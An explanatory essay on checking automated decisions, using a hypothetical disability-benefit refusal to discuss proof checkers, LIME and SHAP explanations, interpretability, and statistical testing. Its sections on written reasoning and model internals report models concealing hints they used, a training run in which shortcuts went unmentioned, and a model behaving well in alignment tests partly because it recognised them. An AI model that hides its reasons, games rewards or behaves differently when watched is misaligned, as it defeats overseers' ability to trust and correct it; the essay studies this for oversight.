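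In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that added a secret back door whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords. The compiler also recognised its own source code and added both tricks to every new version of itself. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code, and someone who read every line of both programs would find nothing wrong. He concluded that inspecting source code cannot protect people from untrusted code, and warned that attackers could hide the same kind of trick at lower levels of the system, even in the hardware.

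Using different tools reduces this risk but can't remove it. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, a language with its own compiler, and prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. de Moura considers it very unlikely that both compilers contain the same bug. His argument is stronger for accidents than for sabotage, because a determined attacker could target both compilers. Similarly, if a check passes on many machines, a hardware fault is unlikely to explain the result.

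How much of this is worth doing depends on where the proof came from. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguish between a proof you wrote yourself, one from a person you trust and one from somebody trying to trick you. AI could belong in the last group if it found cheating easier than proving. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls this concern theoretical because he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

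### When the statement is wrong

A perfect checker would still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so people have to make sure that the specification, the exact statement of what a correct output must satisfy, matches what they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Xena gives a plausible Lean version that refers to "natural numbers" instead of positive whole numbers. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

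Someone would eventually notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had kept the numbers positive but accidentally required c to be smaller than a, the result would be true but trivial, since aⁿ by itself would exceed cⁿ. The kernel would accept a proof of it, and somebody might wrongly announce that they had proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

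The risk grows with the length of the specification. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line in Lean, using definitions that experts have checked. In 2026, an AI company called Axiom announced a formal proof of a theorem with a much longer specification, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases. The best evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

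### The dispute over computer proof

Philosophers argued about proofs that nobody can read long before AI wrote any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, too many to do by hand. Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians could not survey this proof as they could a traditional one, so accepting it meant accepting experimental evidence about a machine.

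Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians in which a genius called Simon at first publishes ordinary proofs, but later only assures his colleagues that he has verified a result. "Simon says" becomes an accepted form of argument. Tymoczko thought "the computer says" had the same form, although people have better evidence about how computers work. This is close to the modern complaint that people believe AI because it seems sophisticated. Lean answers that complaint fairly well, since nobody has to trust Claude or OpenAI's model to accept a theorem. People still rely on a computer to run the checker, but they can choose which checker and which computer.

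De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked proofs about software in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. In their view, nobody would do this for thousands of tedious lines about a computer program, so a machine's message that it had verified the program should inspire little confidence. Small, independently written proof-checking kernels can now provide much of the confidence that they thought only readers could. But they also warned that the specification of a real program could be as long and complicated as the program itself, and that is still the main weakness of program verification.

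The newest objection accepts that the AI-written theorems are true. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argues that mathematicians solve famous problems to gain understanding, and that companies are damaging the field by treating the solutions as a benchmark. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that ideas about understanding, and about what counts as a valid proof, have always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb.

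The two sides disagree more about what mathematics is for than about checking. A reader who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can rely on a proof that nobody understands. The benefit claimant also cares why she was refused, whereas nobody has a grievance about how an AI came up with a true theorem.

### Models that prove their own answers

Most AI models give an answer without a certificate. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to supply both. A "self-proving" model gives an answer and then tries to prove it correct to a fixed checking program, possibly by answering a series of random questions from the program, as in the sumcheck protocol. The model usually succeeds on typical inputs, but the guarantee against wrong answers is much stronger. A wrong answer has almost no chance of passing for any input and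 any model, even one designed to deceive the program.

One test of the idea used greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and the model can prove this by also giving −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

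An ordinary small language model gave the right divisor 99.8% of the time but gave no proof. Models were then trained on examples of successful proofs, and one was also rewarded for producing further proofs that the checker accepted.

| Training | Correct answer | Correct answer with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of successful proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
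| Examples that also showed the intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the best case, users would need another way to answer about 4% of the questions, but they would know which ones. The experiment is a small demonstration, since a method more than 2,000 years old already finds common divisors quickly. This kind of training also requires a checker for the task, so nobody could train the benefit chain's scoring system this way without first deciding exactly what makes a risk score correct.

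### Which parts of a benefit claim have a specification?

The decision to refuse the claimant depends on several questions, only some of which have a specification. Suppose people qualify for a weekly payment if they cannot walk more than 50 metres and have lived in the country for two years.

| Part of the decision | What makes it correct | Possible certificate | What the certificate leaves open |
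|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of any payment | Published rates and deductions | The calculation, line by line | Whether the figures used are true |
| Eligibility | The regulation | Each fact, with the rule applied to it | Whether the agency's formal rule matches the law |
| Extracted walking distance | What the consultant wrote | The page and line of the letter | Whether the consultant was right |
| Severity of her illness | No agreed standard | None | – |
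| Credibility of her account | No agreed standard | None | – |

Eligibility rules can contain ambiguous wording that has to be interpreted before it can be formalised. For example, "cannot walk more than 50 metres" might refer to a single attempt on a good day, or to what a claimant can do repeatedly without severe pain. A programmer who turns the regulation into code has to pick one interpretation, and a proof would then show only that the refusal follows from that interpretation. Lawyers can dispute the choice if the agency publishes it.

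For questions that the rules settle completely, a certificate also addresses part of the grounds claim. If the facts and the regulation imply a refusal, the refusal doesn't depend on the claimant's postcode, even if the postcode influenced the model that found the derivation. The claimant could still have been treated unequally at an earlier stage, for example if the agency used postcodes to decide whose evidence to examine closely.

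For severity and credibility, people disagree about what the right answer would be. The agency could invent a specification, such as measuring severity by hospital visits in the past year. A computer could then check the result perfectly, but someone too ill to travel might count as healthy. Paris and colleagues criticise this kind of substitution. The risk score has the same problem.

Certificates can help with the part of the decision that contains the misread walking distance. If the refusal had to list each fact with its source, including "200 metres, consultant's letter, page 1", the claimant could open her copy of the letter, see that the consultant had written 20, and show the agency where the chain went wrong.

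## Do a system's explanations show how it decided?

A page reference can reveal that a letter was misread, but not why the second system gave the claimant a risk score of 70. If she suspects that her postcode counted against her, the agency could run software that explains the score or give her reasoning written by a language model. Researchers could also examine the scoring model's internal activity. Any of these explanations would support the grounds claim only if it matched the process that produced the score, a property researchers call faithfulness.

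### Explaining a score after the fact

A post-hoc explanation comes from a second procedure, which somebody applies after the black box has given its output. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, describe a leading example called LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME makes altered copies of a case, runs them through the black box and fits a simple formula to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more. If f is the black box, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

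sum over all copies of: weight × (f's output − g's output)²

plus a penalty for complexity. The person running LIME chooses the weights and the penalty, and mathematics does not dictate either choice.

Suppose the scoring system gives 70 to anyone who has a flagged postcode, a gap in her medical records, or both, and gives 20 to everyone else. The claimant has both. LIME cannot see this rule, only the scores of the copies:

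| Copy of the file | Flagged postcode | Gap in records | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 70 | 1 |
| Postcode changed | No | Yes | 70 | 0.1 |
| Gap filled | Yes | No | 70 | 0.1 |
| Both changed | No | No | 20 | 0.01 |

With these weights, the best additive formula is roughly 61 points, plus 4.5 for the postcode and 4.5 for the gap, so the postcode seems to have hardly mattered.

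SHAP, the main alternative, uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among several players. It starts from a comparison file, adds the claimant's features one at a time, and averages each feature's contribution over every possible order. A file with neither the postcode nor the gap scores 20. Adding either one first raises the score by 50, and adding the other then changes nothing, so SHAP assigns 25 points to each.

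The two methods' figures for the postcode differ by a factor of more than five, though both are calculated correctly. LIME gives more weight to small changes to the claimant's file, and changing only one feature leaves her score at 70. SHAP measures how the score changes as the features are added to a file with neither. If the comparison file already has a gap in its records, SHAP gives the postcode no credit, so an agency that wanted to look innocent could choose such a file. The claimant cannot learn from any of these figures that either feature alone was enough to produce her score.

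### "Fool's gold" and interpretable models

Babic and Cohen call explanations of this kind "fool's gold". They imagine a law school that uses a small neural network to choose students by college grades and scores on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The network separates good applicants from bad ones along a curve, and the explanation replaces the curve with a straight line. The line fits well near the average applicant. But an applicant with a very high LSAT score of 175 would conclude that she needed a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires 3.4.

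A defender could draw a new line for each applicant, as LIME does. Babic and Cohen reply that the school would then be giving different formulas to people it had judged with the same network. They compare this to someone who tells a man they are turning him down because he is under six feet tall, but is happily dating a shorter man a month later, so height wasn't the real reason even though it fitted the first case.

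In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should come from interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a points table. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is false for one person in ten, and those people have no way of knowing that theirs is false.

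The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. In Babic and Cohen's invented data, the simple model makes nine mistakes in 150 cases and the network makes six. Rudin argues that the difference often disappears when the data consist of meaningful facts about people. Her best-known example predicts rearrest within two years for male defendants aged 18 to 20, defendants aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and any defendant with more than three. These rules did about as well as the courts' COMPAS system. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate study in which COMPAS did no better than a model with two features.

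Rudin's argument is strong for the claimant's risk score. If the agency used a points table, the claimant could look up the entry for her postcode and complain about it. Rudin's argument is weaker for the system that reads the consultant's letter, because simple models work poorly on text and images. But an explanation is less necessary there, since anyone can compare the system's output with the letter.

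### In defence of explanations

Defenders can answer that an imperfect explanation can still expose a bad reason. For the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25.

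This is good evidence that post-hoc explanations can help people find faults. But the fault was crude, and the students knew that snow has nothing to do with being a wolf. In the benefits example, LIME's 4.5 points could reassure an official who should be worried. A large contribution from the postcode would be a good reason to investigate, but a small one wouldn't clear the agency of wrongdoing.

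Another option is to give an explanation that claims less. Konrad and colleagues mention counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the decision. "Your score would have been 20 with a different postcode and complete records" is a fact about the actual model, which an auditor can confirm by running it with those changes. It isn't meant to describe how the model reached the original score.

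Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, suggest asking for a justification where explanation fails. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which shows that the action was right. In their view, post-hoc methods are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative reasons at most. They point out that an American appeal judge looks for errors and asks whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the trial judge's motives. A reliable and justifiable model could therefore deserve trust even if nobody can explain it.

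That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the refusal was right, but the grounds claim is about the reasons that actually produced it. In one of the paper's examples, an otherwise fair system for allocating donated organs marks down patients who drive red sports cars. The paper uses this to show that understanding a system can reduce trust in it. That is true, but people would still want to know about the rule, and a justification based on the overall pattern of allocations might never reveal it if few patients drove such cars.

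### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. A model generates this reasoning in the same way as any other text, and the reasoning may not show any of the calculations that determine the answer. It still looks more like a record of the decision than LIME's formula does, because the model that makes the decision also writes the reasoning, and does so before answering.

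In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested whether models' written reasoning shows how they reached their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, but others involved wrongdoing, such as a message that gave the answer and said it came from unauthorised access to a system. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. They knew an honest account should mention it because they had planted the hint themselves.

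| Model | Mentioned a hint it had used (average) | Mentioned the "unauthorised access" hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 19% |

In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

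These rates may be too pessimistic for harder problems, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question without much written working but needs written steps to solve something harder. That reassurance is weakening. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less "monitorable" than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The British government's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Neither finding comes from repeating the hint test, but both suggest that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

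Training can also make a model's written reasoning less accurate about what the model did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that penalized shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

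If the figures for solutions and silent shortcuts count the same thing, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were later about 126, and the silent ones rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

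A benefits agency could make the same mistake with good intentions by training its systems never to mention postcodes. The systems might then leave postcodes out of their written reasoning but still use them in decisions. The claimant's letter has a further weakness because the system that drafted it did not compute her score, so its explanation of the score is post hoc.

### Reading a model's internal activity

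Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input, to try to avoid relying on what the model writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn these numbers into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of the activations. A second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse.

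The researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which its internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its output never mentioned this. The method's training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings in other ways.

Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than describing it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, appeared to have stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's alignment tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, which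 its answers alone would not have shown.

An auditor could try the same thing on the scoring system by suppressing whatever activity represents the claimant's postcode. A fall in the score would be direct evidence that the postcode mattered. But under the imagined rule, the score would stay at 70 because the gap in her records was enough by itself to produce it. The auditor would have to suppress both to discover the postcode's effect, and a real model may have thousands of such combinations.

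Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, draws a similar conclusion about hidden bad motives. He expects interpretability to be able to "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Likewise, an auditor who finds that a system used the postcode has learned something definite, but an auditor who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

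Researchers disagree about how fully the mechanisms of neural networks could be understood. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding, and now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. A full understanding has proved difficult to reach. Tools that translate a network's activity into text have progressed further, and Anthropic uses them in its production monitors, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

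Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, partly because of a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of this apparent mixing to the design of early models and to weak tools. With ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in an image model's last layer became easy to interpret, and Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models have roles that researchers can describe concisely and predict.

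Work at Anthropic gives this view some practical support. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even if Cammarata is right, somebody would still have to work out the reasons for a particular refusal from descriptions of single neurons.

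### The open-box fallacy

Konrad and colleagues argue that a regulator should decide whether to allow an AI system based on verification of a specific use, rather than making this kind of understanding the decisive test. They accept that evidence about a model's workings is valuable, but they call treating it as a condition for deployment the "open-box fallacy".

Their first argument is that AI performs unevenly across similar tasks. In one field experiment, AI helped consultants with many kinds of work, but those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. Approving a model in general would hide such differences. Their second argument, a version of the double-standard argument, is that societies license surgeons without inspecting their thinking and rely on safeguards such as exams and supervised practice.

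The paper proposes six requirements. For the benefit chain, they would look roughly like this:

| Requirement | What the agency would have to show |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How many of the claims fall within the use that was approved |
| Verifier strength | A way to check outputs by proof, observation or institutional review |
| Monitoring | A statistically valid plan for detecting failures after launch |
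| Accountability | A named body responsible for the chain |
| Contestability | A way for claimants to get reasons and appeal, with response times and results on record |
| Revocation | Thresholds for withdrawing the chain, and someone with the power to do it |

Each requirement scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if it isn't, and the lowest score is the overall score. An agency that met five of the six would average 0.83 but score 0 overall, so excellent monitoring could not make up for having no appeals. This rule is demanding. The paper cites a review in which only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States had documents containing a prospective study of performance after release. If the other 630 really had no plan for such a study, none of them would be permitted under the rule, including any that help patients.

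The central claim is persuasive. A points table could be easy to understand and still be wrong for a particular group of claimants, while a theorem prover is safe to use with a sound checker even if nobody understands how the prover works. It is less clear how many people commit the fallacy, since the paper notes that the EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems through duties such as documentation, human oversight and monitoring.

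One piece of its evidence also supports less than the paper suggests. In a clinical study, researchers found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well information about hazards could be detected inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it. Konrad and colleagues take this to show that understanding a model doesn't give people control over it. But a regulator can reject a model without being able to repair it, and would have an excellent reason to do so if the output didn't reflect hazards detected inside the model.

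The contestability requirement says claimants must be able to obtain reasons, and the proposed evidence that they can is a documented process with recorded response times and outcomes. An agency could still meet that standard by promptly sending every claimant a LIME formula, even if the formula didn't show how the system decided. The comparison with surgeons doesn't help here, because a patient mostly cares whether the operation works, while a claimant also cares about the reasons for the decision.

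When no plausible check exists, as may be true of the risk score, the paper's rule would forbid the system to decide alone but allow "decision support under a named accountable human". The benefit chain already has an official who releases each letter. But Shaw and Nave's participants usually followed wrong answers even when they could have checked them, so an official who can't check a score may be a weak safeguard.

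## How much can testing from outside establish?

An official who can't check a particular decision can still estimate how often the system gets decisions of that kind wrong, by running cases with known answers through it and counting the mistakes. This requires no certificate, explanation or access to the model's weights. But it only gives evidence about an error rate, and the number of cases tested limits how low a rate anyone can demonstrate.

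### The rule of three

Suppose the agency tests its extraction system on 3,000 letters whose contents it has confirmed, and the system reads every one correctly. Its failure rate might still be above zero, because a system that makes rare mistakes can read 3,000 letters correctly by luck. If it misreads a proportion p of all letters, the chance that it reads all n letters in a test correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ.

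The tester wants the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, and so solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 letters this is 1 in 1,000. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test, so the agency can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. If the agency handles a million letters, the system could still misread as many as 1,000 of them.

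Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 and credited it to Hanley. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a disaster can't rule out a risk of 1 in 20. If the extraction system had misread even one of the 3,000 letters, the upper limit would have risen to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 in 1,000.

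The true rate may be far below the limit, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as too pessimistic for this reason. The pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits, as they might for the four systems in the benefit chain.

### When a clean test misleads

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent, that they are representative of the cases the system will handle, and that the system doesn't change.

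Cases are not independent if the same cause could make the system fail on many of them. Suppose the 3,000 letters came from 30 consultants, and the system reads each consultant's handwriting either always correctly or always wrongly. The agency has then in effect done only 30 tests, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% of letters to about 10% of consultants.

Choosing representative cases is also difficult. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody then knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Even a representative sample may include few cases like the claimant's. If one letter in 20 is handwritten, only about 150 of the 3,000 tests involve handwriting, so the limit for those letters is 2%.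 The cases may also change after the test, for example if advisers learn which phrases lower the risk score and start using them.

Updates cause a different problem. Littlewood and Strigini warn that trying to fix one fault may introduce a worse one, and that the only way to become confident in the fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure. An agency that changes its extraction system after 3,000 clean tests therefore can't assume the old limit still holds. It could run the same letters again, but if developers have used them to find and fix mistakes, the new version may do better on those letters than on new ones.

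The tester also has to recognise mistakes. If the officials who prepared the answers misread a smudged figure in the same way as the system, they will record its mistake as a success.

### Very high reliability

Some systems need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

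In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate the reliability that life-critical software needs by testing it. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

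Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking how long a program will keep working if it has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, they derived

chance of running for a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has only a 50% chance of working for as long again. If the agency applied the same formula to letters, 3,000 tests without a mistake would imply a 50% chance that the next 3,000 letters contain no mistakes, and a 0.3% chance that the next million contain none.

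Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. That is less than a fourfold improvement, but the total running time had grown almost 12-fold between those two failures.

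A supplier's record gives only limited assurance about its next project. If a development method has met its target on all four previous projects, and the observer knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it a 5 in 6 chance of doing so on the next. Butler and Finelli also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because this assumes that the programs fail independently. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

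These results are less discouraging for a benefits agency than for an aircraft maker. The agency could reasonably accept one misread letter in 1,000 if claimants had a good way to correct the error, and a computer can read 3,000 letters quickly. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that very high reliability can be measured in systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. They add that the tester must determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. If a doctor needed two hours to establish the truth about each claimant, 3,000 cases would take one doctor more than three years.

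### Outcomes that nobody sees

For some decisions, no amount of expert review would supply the answer. A lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases him. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. The "labels" are the known outcomes, and they are selective because earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe.

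D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. Its records came from human loan officers:

| Loan officer's decision | AI system's recommendation | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid |
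| Approve | Refuse | Whether the borrower repaid, and so whether the AI was right to object |
| Refuse | Approve | Nothing about repayment |
| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing about repayment |

The company could therefore test the AI where it was stricter than the officers but not where it was more generous. Suppose the AI would approve 650 applicants. Officers approved 550 of them, of whom 50 defaulted, and refused the other 100. The default rate among the 650 could be anywhere from 7.7%, if all 100 would have repaid, to 23.1%, if none would have. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

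Testing only on approved applicants can be badly misleading. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain, where the lender, Monedo, had approved 1,967 at random. Of the applicants accepted in the usual way, 39% fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

Random approval is the most direct remedy because it reveals outcomes for people the lender would normally turn away. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that it is also expensive, since the lender has to make many loans it expects to lose money on. Kozodoi and colleagues tested a cheaper method that estimates the missing outcomes from existing risk scores. When they ignored rejected applicants, their estimate of the model's area under the curve was typically off by about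 0.12, and the new method reduced this error to about 0.01. But they needed the random sample to measure that improvement.

Courts can't release dangerous defendants at random, but some judges are more lenient than others. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used this difference to study bail in New York City, with records of 758,027 defendants. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working at the time, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore take the defendants released by the most lenient judges, whose behaviour after release was known, and check which of them an algorithm would have jailed to match the stricter judges' jailing rate.

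The stricter judges jailed an extra 13% of defendants compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, and had 18.7% less "crime", which in the New York data meant failing to appear in court. Jailing the same number of extra people in order of the algorithm's predicted risk would have reduced it by 32.9%. This comparison is strong evidence that the algorithm ranked defendants better than the judges did, because it doesn't require guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved.

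The paper's best-known estimate does require such guesses. It suggests that an algorithm could reduce crime by about 25% without jailing more people, but only by releasing some defendants whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But a judge might have jailed someone because of threats he made in the courtroom, which the records don't mention. The researchers found similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden information, but later methods still need assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates only by assuming that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing, and otherwise gives a range.

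The benefits agency's version of the problem is easier to solve. Examining a refused claimant again might show whether she was entitled to the money, though paying her wouldn't. The agency could pick refusals at random and have doctors reassess the claimants without seeing the original decisions. If the doctors found no wrong refusals in 300 reassessments, the rule of three would put the rate of wrong refusals at no more than 1%, with 95% confidence. Counting successful appeals is a poor substitute, because people who appeal may have stronger cases or more help than those who give up.

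### Held-out data and leakage

A model can do well on the data it learned from by memorising them, so researchers set some data aside and test the model only on those. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, measured all their algorithm's results on defendants held out from training. Any claim about how well a model predicts needs this kind of test, but the test fails if the held-out data contain clues that won't be available in real use.

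Kapoor and Narayanan call this data leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts, created by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Suppose the agency trains a model to predict which claims are unfounded, and its old files include a code that officials entered after refusing a claim. The model could learn to rely on that code, and would then do very well on the held-out files, which include it, but badly on new claims, which don't have it yet. Leakage can also occur if one of a person's claims is in the training data and another is in the test data.

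The 2022 survey collected 20 papers that reported errors affecting 329 studies in 17 fields. By May 2024 the project's running list, also called *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, covering 648 affected studies in 30 fields. Leakage occurred in every field on the list, and some of the studies had reached wildly overoptimistic conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan describe their original count as a lower bound. They gathered known failures instead of examining a random sample, so the count doesn't show what share of all studies have the problem.

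### Preregistration and replication

A tester who runs many tests and reports only the best result can also make a poor system look good. Suppose a supplier has 20 versions of a model, each of which fails on one case in 1,000, and tests each version on 3,000 fresh cases. Each version has a 5% chance of passing every case, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 64%. If the supplier publishes only that result, the rule of three no longer gives 95% confidence.

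Researchers can preregister a test by publishing, before they run it, which version of the system they will test, on which cases, and what will count as a failure. Readers can then tell whether the researchers changed the measure or dropped an unwelcome result. Preregistration doesn't help if the plan itself is bad, since a supplier can preregister a test made up entirely of easy cases.

External replication, in which different people test the system on data from somewhere else, can expose some of the remaining faults. A model that relied on one agency's refusal codes would probably do much worse on another agency's files. But a failure there might only mean that the other agency's claimants are different, so it wouldn't prove the first result wrong. The claimant's agency would still need evidence from its own claims.

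### From accurate predictions to better decisions

A model that predicts well may not improve the decisions of the people who use it. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, separates three questions that people often confuse: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and how it changes what judges decide. Researchers can at least partly answer the first two from old records or invented cases, but the third requires evidence from people using the tool.

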